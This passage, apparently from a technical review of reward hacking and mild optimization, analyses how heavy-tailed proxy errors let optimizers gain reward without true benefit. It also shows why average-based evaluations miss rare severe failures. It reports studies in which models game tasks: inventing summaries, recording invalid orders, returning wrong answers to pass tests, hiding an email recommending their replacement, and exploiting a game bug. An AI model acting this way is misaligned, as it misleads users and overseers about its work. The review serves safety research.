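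Published scores show how narrow reward models' scales are. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six recent reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. On one set of grade-school maths answers, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI gave correct answers an average score of 0.42 and wrong answers −0.86. On that scale, a failure 4,000 times as bad as a wrong answer would need a score of about −5,100.

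Scores with a hard limit have the same problem. Zhou found that Detoxify, a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1, scored a violent threat in a story, a sports fan's rant and a report of an argument on a bus within 0.003 of each other. The limit also distorted estimates of the tail index. On the original scale, the estimates for four language models were between about 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the scores to log odds, which have no upper limit, the estimates at a higher threshold were between −0.18 and 0, and the fit was good.

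In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that existing theoretical results on misspecified objectives usually compare a system with the best possible one, so they also fail to distinguish a disappointing outcome from a catastrophic one. They propose two other reference points. Baseline value is the value of the outcome if nobody deploys the system. Orthogonal value is the value of the outcome if the world follows a course unrelated to human preferences, as though people had never improved anything. A robot that knocks over a vase lowers value slightly below the baseline, while a catastrophe lowers it much of the way to orthogonal value.

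These reference points would give a gold score the range it lacks, but Marklund and colleagues still define performance as an expected value. If a system matched the baseline except for a one-in-10,000 chance of falling all the way to orthogonal value, its expected performance would drop by only 0.01% of the distance between the two. It would look safer than a system that reliably falls 1% of the way. A tester would therefore still need to report the failure rate separately.

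### How a tiny KL divergence can buy a huge proxy reward

The third reason concerns the optimization itself. Kwa and colleagues treat proxy reward as the sum of true reward and an error, and ask what happens when the error is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Financial returns are an example.

Their Theorem 1 starts with any heavy-tailed distribution that has a finite mean. However high a mean someone asks for, and however small a KL divergence they allow, another distribution satisfies both demands. To construct it, pick a very high level t and raise the probability of exceeding t to c/t, where c is the desired gain. Scale everything below t down slightly to make room. The outputs above t now add at least (c/t) × t, or c, to the mean. The KL cost is at most about

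(c/t) × ln(1 / base probability of exceeding t)

In a heavy-tailed distribution, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks toward zero as t increases, while the gain stays at c or more. In an exponential distribution, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the penalty does not shrink to zero.

For example, suppose the base policy's proxy reward follows a Pareto distribution in which the probability of exceeding x is 1/x² for any x above 1. Its mean is 2. Take t = 10,000 and c = 5. The base policy exceeds t once in 100 million outputs, and the new policy exceeds it once in 2,000. In this distribution, the outputs above t have an average reward of 2t, or 20,000, so they add 10 to the mean. The KL divergence is

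0.0005 × ln(0.0005 / 0.00000001) + 0.9995 × ln 0.9995 ≈ 0.0054 − 0.0005 = 0.0049 nats

The mean proxy reward has risen from 2 to 12 with less than a thousandth of the KL divergence of best-of-1,000. If the base rewards had followed an exponential distribution with the same mean, this gain would have required a KL divergence of at least 3.2 nats.

| Level t | Base policy exceeds t | New policy exceeds t | Gain in mean proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
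|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 9.9 | 0.26 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 | 10 | 0.0049 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 200,000 | 10 | 0.00007 | 25 |

A test sample may easily miss the change. With t at one million, 10,000 outputs from the new policy would contain no extreme output 95% of the time, and the non-extreme outputs would look just like the base policy's. Chi-squared divergence does reflect the change here, but if the probability of exceeding x were 1/x^1.5, it would also shrink to zero as t grew. Quantilizers and best-of-n samplers cap the density ratio, which is already 50,000 in the middle row, so they cannot follow this construction as t grows without bound.

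Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. A language model generates text one token at a time, and a reward model scores only the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts therefore corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities, including the one Theorem 1 requires. If the base policy's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some language model has an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the base policy.

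Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true reward is light-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially, then its mean approaches the base policy's mean as the KL divergence goes to zero. Such policies therefore gain unlimited proxy reward but no true reward over the base policy.

### Extreme errors and extreme costs

These theorems concern the tail of the proxy's error, which determines how much an optimizer can gain by producing extreme outputs. The harm depends on what those outputs do, so the error can have a heavy tail when true cost does not, and vice versa. In the middle row of the table, one output in 2,000 has an enormous proxy reward. If those outputs are gibberish that confuses the reward model, each one loses the shop a helpful reply worth $5, or a quarter of a cent averaged over all replies. If they are instructions for running the recalled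 heater, the cost averaged over all replies is $10, twice what a helpful reply is worth.

Light-tailed error therefore does not rule out rare disasters. The shop's ratings are capped at five stars, so they cannot have a heavy upper tail, but the rating model still gives a dangerous reply five stars. The finding that mean true reward stays near the base policy's level also assumes that true reward is light-tailed. If losses are heavy-tailed, the construction in Theorem 1 applies to them too, and a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy can have an arbitrarily large average loss.

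### What light tails and independence would guarantee

In the optimistic case, described by Theorem 4, error and true reward are both light-tailed and independent, and true reward has no upper limit. Reducing the KL penalty β towards zero then makes the mean true reward of the exact KL-regularized policy grow without limit. This policy weights outcomes by exp(proxy reward / β), which equals exp(true reward / β) × exp(error / β). Because error and true reward are independent, the two factors act separately, so the policy favours high true reward as strongly as it would with a perfect proxy. This argument works when both tails are as light as a bell curve's, so that the averages it uses are finite for every β.

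In Theorem 5, a minimum threshold for proxy reward replaces the KL penalty, which makes the system a quantilizer with q equal to the share of outputs that pass. If the error is independent of true reward and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than before), and true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, then mean true reward returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. This happens because proxy reward is the sum of true reward and error, and by far the most likely explanation for a huge sum is a huge error and an ordinary true reward. A quantilizer with a very small q would then gain nothing on average, while its worst-case ceiling on failures keeps rising as q shrinks.

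Gui and colleagues add an intermediate case for best-of-n, assuming that true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. With bell-curve errors, average true reward approaches its maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off at a lower value. With heavy-tailed errors it returns to the base policy's average, but the return can be slow. For one mildly heavy-tailed error in their simulations, the average was still rising at n = 512, so a developer who stopped there would have seen only improvement.

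Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. True reward had twice the standard deviation of the error, except with one error distribution that had infinite variance. With bell-curve errors, average true reward rose across the whole range of n. In five of the six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined. With the infinite-variance error, it never rose significantly above its starting point.

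They also produced the effect in a small language model with about a billion parameters. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained the model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a penalty that adjusted automatically to keep KL divergence near a target. At first the model wrote sensible text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it filled its text with the word, and its proxy reward passed one billion. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this, so the experiment shows only that catastrophic Goodhart can happen in training.

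### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They first used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The Pythia model's scores roughly followed a bell curve. Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The researchers then had Starling score 16,000 texts generated by the chat model Llama 2 7B, which is closer to how people use reward models. Those scores also roughly followed a bell curve, with no sign of a heavy upper tail.

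Random samples seldom reach the far tail, so the researchers also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, only about 2.6 points above the average for Llama's ordinary text. Llama was also extraordinarily unlikely to write it, with a log-probability of −1,339.7. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL divergence of

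0.01 × (1,339.7 + ln 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats

and would gain only about 0.026 in mean reward. Best-of-n sampling would not reach 13.35 nats until n was about 1.7 million. This is the reverse of the Pareto example, where 0.0049 nats bought a gain of 10.

These results are good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but they do not rule it out. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. By the rule of three, the 16,000 generated texts could have missed any kind of output rarer than about one in 5,000. The tests also measured the tail of the whole reward, not of its error. A light-tailed reward can still have a heavy-tailed error, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual. Zhou's corrected estimates for toxicity scores are consistent with Kwa and colleagues' conclusion, but Zhou notes that they did not check whether their tail estimates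 were stable across thresholds.

Tests of newer reward models mostly suggest that reward scores have light tails on ordinary prompts. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tail of reward scores closely matches a truncated bell curve across various prompts and models. On one set of maths problems, Yano and colleagues found that skewed bell curves passed a goodness-of-fit test much more often than Laplace distributions did, though they did not test directly for heavy tails. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates tail shape separately for each prompt, using rewards that run from 0 to 1. Because these rewards are capped, the mean proxy reward cannot grow without limit, whatever the estimated shape.

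Training against a reward model may make the tail of its rewards heavier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. They then trained a small model to exploit Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading open reward model, by feeding it raw token sequences without the prompts. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards grew heavier than a bell curve's. This doesn't establish a heavy tail in the strict sense, and it describes the trained policy, whereas the theorems are about the base policy. But it does suggest that testing a reward model on ordinary text can miss heavier tails that appear under optimization.

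Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that count large density ratios more heavily. The order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. In the same attack, an order-4 penalty reduced the extreme rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence caps the gain in mean proxy reward for many heavy-tailed distributions, but their theorem does not cover Pareto tails like the one in the example above.

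### Light tails without independence

Kwa and colleagues doubt that error and true reward are independent in practice. Other researchers had seen average true reward fall under heavy optimization. By Theorem 4, this cannot happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed light-tailed, so they think the likely explanation is that error and true reward are dependent.

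In one example, the proxy is exactly right for very good and very bad outputs but makes large bell-curve errors on mediocre ones. The errors average zero at every level of true reward. As the proxy threshold rises, nearly all the outputs that pass are mediocre ones whose errors raised their proxy scores, so average true reward stops growing. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors are largest for the worst outputs, best-of-n can do worse than picking at random, even with bell-curve errors.

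The newer reward models show signs of this kind of dependence. Yano and colleagues found that correct answers had higher average scores in every setting they tabulated, but for most of the reward models, wrong answers had more widely spread scores. As n grows, the spread matters more than the average. If wrong answers score 2 points lower on average but have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, then by their approximation, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at

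n ≈ exp(2² / (2 × 0.5²)) = e⁸ ≈ 3,000

Their results also show how an average over problems can hide a decline on some of them. With one of the Skywork reward models, raising n from 32 to 8,192 increased overall accuracy from 33% to 39%, but accuracy fell from 16% to 5% on the subset of problems where they identified reward hacking. The decline is unsurprising because they selected those problems for reward hacking, but it isn't visible in the overall average.

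Gui and colleagues found fewer problems in a broader set of tests, which covered 65 combinations of a task and a reward model across maths, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following. Failures at the top of the reward ranking were rare, and all of them were in code generation. The tests used only 32 responses per prompt, so they could not reveal problems that appear with more responses. Both sets of results also measure whether answers are correct, and a wrong answer to a maths problem is not a severe failure.

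### The cost of limiting the reward

A developer can prevent catastrophic Goodhart by bounding the reward. In the theorems, unlimited proxy reward comes from unlimited errors, and clipping the reward to a fixed range rules out such errors. Researchers who train systems on Atari games routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can create a new error when true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading system's true reward is profit, which depends heavily on a few huge gains or losses. If its designers clip the reward, they remove the extreme errors but also score a ruinous loss the same as a moderate one, so the system has no incentive to avoid the ruinous loss more.

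## Controlled experiments and what they measured

Most experiments on mild optimization and reward hacking report average true reward. A few count how often a system games its instructions, and some recent ones train models on the worst part of their output distribution. The number of trials limits how rare a failure each experiment could detect. By the rule of three, n trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure if the failure rate is about 3/n, or somewhat less when n is very small. Among the five studies whose sample sizes allow this calculation, the most sensitive could have detected a failure rate of about one in 1,700.

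### Quantilizers in three games

Carey altered three standard test environments so that the reward the system receives differs from what the designer wants.

- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill as fast as possible. The proxy reward is how far to the right the car is at each step. A system that maximizes the proxy stays on the right-hand hill and never finishes.
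- In Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot should stay up and travel far. The proxy is how far it leans forward at the ankle, and the maximizer leans until it falls over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score. The true reward subtracts a penalty for the time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers, where a player can keep it bouncing indefinitely by nudging the table.

To build the quantilizers, Carey collected 901, 3,835 and 380 human games respectively and ranked them by proxy reward. He kept the top half, quarter, tenth or hundredth and trained a neural network to predict the player's next action in those games. He compared these networks with an imitator trained on all the games and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. He reports mean rewards over five training runs with different random seeds.

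The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizer in all three games, but only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation. Those with larger q in Hopper did about as well as the imitator, and the quantilizers in the other two games did somewhat worse than it. Carey's abstract suggests a stronger result, stating that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. Unexpectedly, Hopper gave the best result, even though Video Pinball is the only game where the hidden part of the reward has an upper limit, and therefore the only one where a quantilizer has a guarantee on its true reward.

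The ceiling of p/q also didn't apply to the Hopper quantilizer. The human players could push each joint with full force in either direction or not at all. At test time, Carey averaged the network's predictions into a single push, so a network that gave 60% to forward and 40% to backward would push forward with a fifth of full force. No human player could have made that push, so its base probability is zero and its density ratio is infinite. Taylor's argument therefore puts no limit on what this policy might do.

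Carey does not state how many test episodes each mean is based on, but the number of demonstrations alone limits what anyone could conclude about rare failures. Even if none of the 380 pinball games contained a particular kind of disaster, its rate among such players could still be as high as one in 127, and an exact quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then produce it in 79% of games. The same calculation gives 33% for Mountain Car and 8% for Hopper. The top 1% of the 380 pinball games is also only about four games, which is very little for a network to learn from. With five seeds, a fault that arises in fewer than 45% of training runs could plausibly be absent from all five.

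More test episodes would not have helped much, because these games contain no severe failures. A car that never reaches the flag or a robot that falls over only gets a low score.

### A grid world where the failure rate can be recovered

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and colleagues tested a quantilizing agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four tiles are goals with a true reward of 0.9 per step. One corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and ordinary tiles give 0.1. As defined in the paper, the agent wanders until it has visited every tile, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. The researchers ran each agent 100 times for a million steps.

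Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, got stuck on the corrupt tile and earned an average true reward between 0.009 and 0.031. With four goal tiles and a threshold of 0.8, the quantilizing agent earned 0.765, with a standard deviation of 0.32 across runs.

The paper reports only averages and their spread, but here we can work out the failure rate from the averages. Observed and true reward differ only on the corrupt tile, where they differ by 1, so the difference between their averages is the share of time the agent spent there. We can then compare that share with the ceiling of p/q. A random tile is corrupt with probability p = 1/25. With four goal tiles, five tiles pass the threshold, so q = 5/25 and the ceiling is 20%. An exact quantilizer would reach this ceiling, because the corrupt tile always passes.

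| Goal tiles | Average observed reward | Average true reward | Share of time on the corrupt tile | Ceiling, p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 93% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.944 | 0.504 | 44% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.915 | 0.765 | 15% | 20% |

With 100 runs, 15% is consistent with 20%, and 44% is a little too high to be easily explained by chance. The 93% with a single goal tile can't be due to chance. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 reduced it to 46%, although any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 should select the same two tiles. The agent that ran must therefore have differed from its definition, and with one goal tile it failed at nearly twice the theoretical maximum rate. The quantilizer still beat Q-learning in every setting, so that comparison alone would not reveal the problem.

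The standard deviation of 0.32 is what one would expect if about 15 of the 100 runs stayed on the corrupt tile and the rest stayed on a goal tile. In that case, hardly any run would have earned close to the average of 0.765.

This method can recover a failure rate only because there is one kind of failure and its effect on the reward is known. The failure was also common to begin with, at 4% of tiles. A hundred runs could not have shown a failure rate below about 3%.

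### Stronger optimizers and flawed rewards

In the standard experiment on language models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2023) optimized against a learned proxy and tracked the average score from a gold reward model as the KL divergence from the base policy grew. The average gold score first rose and then fell. Many later studies have plotted the same kind of curve. Each point on it is a mean, so a model could produce severe failures more often while its curve was still rising.

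In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when the optimizer becomes more capable and the flawed reward stays the same. They built nine flawed proxies for four tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, increasing the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, and compared proxy reward with true reward. The agents were ordinary reinforcement learners, with no penalty for departing from a base policy.

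True reward fell as agents grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a particular size. In one traffic task, designers want short commutes but reward high average speed. Small networks steer a car from a slip road into the main traffic, which slows the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stop the car on the slip road permanently. Average speed rises because the many cars on the main road move faster, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrive. Little in the results for smaller networks suggested that this would happen.

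These drops happen suddenly as model size increases, but the failures behind them are not rare. A network above the threshold routinely blocks the slip road, so a handful of simulations is enough to reveal the problem. To label policies as acceptable or problematic, Pan and colleagues estimated each policy's true reward from 5 to 32 simulations. Five simulations could miss a failure that happens 45% of the time, and 32 could miss one that happens 9% of the time.

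Pan and colleagues' insulin task shows that average reward can fall even as severe failures become less likely. The proxy is the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks lowered the medical risk but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues count this as a drop in true reward, but for somebody who mainly wants to avoid emergencies, the larger networks were safer.

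The second result comes from Riverraid, where one proxy rewards the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Proxy and true reward generally rose together as networks grew, so this case does not count as misaligned. But some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level, and they collected the proxy reward without moving.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether detectors could identify a bad policy by measuring the distance between its actions and a trusted policy's at each step. A detector scores 100% if it always ranks problematic policies as more suspicious than acceptable ones, and would score 50% by guessing. One detector, based on the average distance, scored 89% on a traffic bottleneck but 45% on the pandemic task. Every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one task. Mild optimization limits a similar kind of distance, but as these results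 show, distance alone isn't enough to tell whether the changed actions are harmful.

### Counting how often models game a task

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a language model can score well by doing something its user would not want. They counted instances of this behavior instead of averaging scores.

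In a data-entry setting, the model has to summarize three articles, but one of the files is empty. The model can see that the checker tests only the format of the answers, and it games the task if it invents a summary without mentioning the missing file. In a sales setting, there are too few valid orders to meet the model's quota, and it games the task if it records invalid ones to reach the quota. In two coding settings, one of the tests expects a wrong answer, so a program can pass every test only by returning that wrong answer. The remaining settings include a customer service agent that may withhold the link to a rating form from angry customers, and an email assistant that may hide a message recommending its replacement.

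All the frontier models tested were from 2025, and all gamed at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Telling models not to use the specific exploit reduced gaming to near zero in the sales setting but helped much less in the coding settings. Giving models permission to skip an impossible task cut the data entry rate to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%.

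The comparison most relevant to mild optimization used four pairs of open-weight models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Gaming was 32% to 170% more common after training, depending on the pair. Averaged over models, it rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones. Some of this increase reflects greater competence, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the harder tasks to game them.

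The safety argument for mild optimization requires this kind of before-and-after measurement. Comparing these increases with the ceilings on a mild optimizer would also require knowing how far the training moved each model from its starting point, for example as a KL divergence or a largest density ratio. The events are also neither rare nor severe. The researchers designed the settings to make gaming tempting and easy, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

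The study's samples were too small to rule out low failure rates. The coding results use 80 problems, so finding no gaming would still be compatible with a gaming rate of up to 3.7%. The sales results come from running a single prompt 100 times, which could miss a failure rate of up to 3%. Repeating one prompt also can't reveal failures that only unusual prompts trigger, and a sales prompt with slightly different emails might have a very different failure rate.

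In the customer service and email settings, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report the gaming rate as a difference between two rates and count negative differences as zero, which makes small values hard to interpret. Suppose a model leaves out the rating link half the time whatever the customer's mood, and the researchers run 100 conversations of each kind. The difference would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the reported gaming rate would average about 3% even though the model does not game at all.

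### The case for averages

Researchers have good reasons to report averages. Detecting a change in the average of a tenth of a standard deviation at two standard errors takes 400 outputs, whereas ruling out a one-in-a-million failure takes three million. Averages also let two teams that use the same scorer compare their methods without agreeing on which outputs count as severe failures. And they show where optimization starts to do harm. The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found are clear in the average, and seeing one is reason enough for a developer to stop.

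If the score has a known maximum, the average can also give an upper bound on the failure rate. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and every failure scores 0, an average of 0.95 means that at most 5% of outputs are failures. In the grid world with four goal tiles, the average was 0.765 out of a possible 0.9, so the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 15%. The bound is low only when the average is close to the maximum. To guarantee a failure rate below one in a million on the 0-to-1 scale, the average would have to be above 0.999999, which no policy that sometimes writes mediocre answers could achieve.

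The usual advice to stop optimizing when average true reward peaks doesn't protect against severe failures either. In simulations by Kwa and colleagues, average true reward under best-of-n often peaked at an n between roughly 100 and 1,000. If the proxy ranks severe failures highly, stopping at that peak would still make them 100 to 1,000 times as common.

### Training on the worst outputs

Some researchers have changed the training objective so that bad outputs count for more. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) modifies ordinary KL-regularized training to optimize CVaR, the average over a specified worst fraction of cases.

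1. In each iteration, the model completes 128 prompts, and a fixed reward model scores the results.
2. For the first 30 iterations, the model learns from all 128. If it learned only from the worst ones from the start, it would see too few examples of success.
3. After that, the algorithm drops a growing share of the best-scoring outputs, until the model learns only from the worst 40% of each batch for film reviews or the worst 20% for online comments. It reaches this level after 95% of training.
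4. Throughout, a penalty that adjusts itself aims to keep the KL divergence from the starting model near 6 nats.

The tasks are to continue a film review so that it becomes positive and to continue a possibly toxic comment without toxicity. Most experiments use GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a few use the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. The main results are average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts.

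| Task and model | Ordinary KL-regularized training | CVaR training |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Higher scores are better. For GPT-2, the improvement on film reviews is only about twice its standard error over three training seeds, while that on Wikipedia comments is about ten times its standard error. The GPT-J result comes from a single seed. CVaR training also improved the average over all prompts in the two experiments where the paper reports it, GPT-J on film reviews and GPT-2 on web text, probably because the hard prompts had the most room for improvement. The training also made the text slightly less fluent.

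These are good results for hard prompts, but they don't measure rare failures. Chaudhary and colleagues define the tail of the film review task as prompts that score below −2.5. In the test data, more than 1,800 of 25,000 prompts scored below −2.8, so the tail contains at least 7% of prompts. They again report a mean for this tail. A model could raise that mean by improving its typical responses to angry reviews while its worst responses became more frequent.

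The most sensitive test sample among the five studies had 5,000 prompts, with one output each. The study could have detected a failure rate as low as one in 1,700 if it had counted failures over the whole sample.

CVaR training can also do only so much about very rare failures, because CVaR over the worst fraction α gives each of those outputs only 1/α times the weight it has in the mean, or five times at 20%. Suppose the appliance shop's dangerous reply, which costs $20,000, occurs once in a million emails. It lowers the mean by 2 cents, the 20% CVaR by 10 cents, and the 5% CVaR by 40 cents. The training signal would still come almost entirely from useless replies, which cost the shop $5 each and are far more common.

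Training on sampled outputs can miss rare failures entirely. The film review model wrote 194 × 128, or about 25,000, outputs during training, so a failure with a fixed rate of one in a million would have had a 2.5% chance of appearing even once. If it never appeared, the algorithm would have had no example to learn from, whatever fraction of the batch it kept. The KL penalty would not have helped much either, since a budget of 6 nats is enough for a one-in-a-million failure to reach 48% of outputs.

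### Setting targets for quantiles

*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents a method called Quantile-Guided Alignment. A developer chooses one or more quantiles of the reward distribution and states how much each should improve. For example, they might ask for a better score at the 5th percentile of conversations and leave the median alone. They can also set targets for several rewards at once. The method enforces these targets during training by adding terms to the ordinary reward.

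A reward for single outputs can generally enforce a target for a whole distribution if the target is restated as a probability. For example, requiring the 5% quantile to be at least t is the same as requiring at most 5% of outputs to score below t. An algorithm can therefore subtract a penalty from the reward of every output that scores below t, and raise the penalty until at most 5% of outputs do.

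Wang and colleagues report substantially better quality at the quantiles they targeted in conversation and code generation, with overall performance maintained. A developer could in principle set a target at one in a million, but would have to estimate that quantile from samples. With 1,000 outputs, about 50 lie below the 5% quantile, which is enough for a rough estimate. Only one is expected to lie below the 0.1% quantile, and 1,000 outputs are far too few to estimate a one-in-a-million quantile. A model can also meet a target at 5% by improving the outputs near the boundary and leaving the worst ones unchanged.

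### Comparing whole cost distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method that tries to control every quantile of the harm scores at once. RAD builds on Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm (the cost). Safe RLHF maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit, so very harmless outputs can compensate for very harmful ones.

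RAD replaces the limit on average cost with a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. A policy meets this condition relative to another if, for every cost level, the first policy is no more likely than the second to exceed it. If an optimized policy met the condition relative to its base policy, it would make severe failures no more common at any severity threshold, at least according to the cost model. That would be a stronger guarantee than the ceilings for quantilizers, best-of-n or KL-regularized policies, which all allow failures to become more common.

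Exact dominance is hard to enforce, so Chittepu and colleagues approximate it. They draw outputs from both policies, score their costs, sort each set by cost, and compare the sets quantile by quantile. Where the new policy has the lower cost, they record the difference, and otherwise they record zero. The training constraint requires the sum of these differences, weighted by the share of outputs, to reach a chosen minimum. To make the constraint usable in training, they treat it as a problem of moving probability from one distribution to the other at the least transport cost, and they solve a smoothed version.

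A positive sum does not prove dominance. This is a serious gap for rare failures, because the constraint as written does not penalize quantiles where the new policy is worse. For example, training could eliminate useless replies, each counted as a $5 cost, but make dangerous replies, each counted as a $20,000 cost, ten times as common.

| | Base policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Useless replies | 1,000 in 10,000 | 0 |
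| Dangerous replies | 1 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Average cost | $2.50 | $20.00 |
| Recorded improvement | – | about $0.50 |

The new policy's recorded improvement is about 50 cents, because its cost is lower at roughly 10% of quantiles and the increase in dangerous replies counts as zero. It would therefore satisfy a constraint requiring an improvement of 40 cents, but it would fail the older limit on average cost. Smoothing makes the comparison between quantiles less exact, so the practical algorithm may behave somewhat differently, but a developer who relies on RAD should still check the worst quantiles separately.

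RAD also lets the developer weight the quantiles. Equal weights correspond to the mean, and putting all the weight on the highest costs gives CVaR. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a medical system could use weights much stricter about harm than a general assistant would. But RAD represents each set of costs by N quantiles, each covering an equal share of the outputs, so with N = 100 a single value stands for the worst 1%. No choice of weights can distinguish a one-in-a-million disaster from the other outputs in that 1%.

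In experiments, RAD produced less harmful responses than both Safe RLHF and the starting model, and its helpfulness was competitive with Safe RLHF's. The advantage held on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that differs from the training data. These results are evidence that RAD reduces common kinds of harm and that the improvement carries over to new prompts.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness: the automatic scorer may disagree with people about which outputs are bad. The method calibrates the scorer against human judgements so that, with high confidence, a weighted average of the model's loss quantiles stays below a set limit. CVaR is one such average, and here too it gives limited weight to a very rare output.

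*Best-of-Tails* is mainly relevant to the upper end of the reward distribution, because it estimates tail shape for high proxy rewards. A best-of-n sampler could select less aggressively when that tail is heavy. But the estimates would not reveal that a reply with an ordinary five-star rating was dangerous, and a few dozen drafts per prompt provide little information about outputs that appear once in a million.

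### How far into the tail the samples reach

The table compares the five studies with usable sample sizes. The last column gives the smallest failure rate at which 95% of samples of the study's size would contain at least one failure, assuming independent trials and a grader that recognizes every failure.

| Study | What it reports | Sample | Smallest failure rate it could have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
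| Pan and colleagues | Mean true reward | 5 to 32 simulations per policy | 45% to 9% |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Rate of gaming | 80 coding problems, or 100 repeats of one sales prompt | 3.7%, or 3% |
| *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* | Mean observed and true reward | 100 runs per agent | 3% |
| Carey | Mean true reward | 380 to 3,835 human games | 1 in 127 to 1 in 1,300, for the human players only |
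| Chaudhary and colleagues | Mean reward on the hardest prompts | 5,000 prompts | 1 in 1,700 |

Even the largest of these samples is 600 times too small to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. Only Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report a rate of bad events, and those events are common.

Methods that target the "tail" mostly work with the worst few per cent of outputs, or even the worst 40%, so the term can be misleading. A one-in-a-million failure accounts for only one in 50,000 of the worst 5% of outputs. The other 49,999 are mostly rude, unhelpful or mildly toxic, and a method can improve all of them without changing how often the severe failure occurs.

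## Estimating how often one prompt leads to a harmful output

A language model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if somebody sends the same request thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this in five open-weight chat models, using 313 plainly worded harmful requests from the StrongREJECT safety benchmark. For each request, they first generated one output by always choosing the most likely next token. They then drew 10,000 random outputs using the model's own probabilities, and an automatic judge scored each one for harmfulness.

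| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in the single output | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

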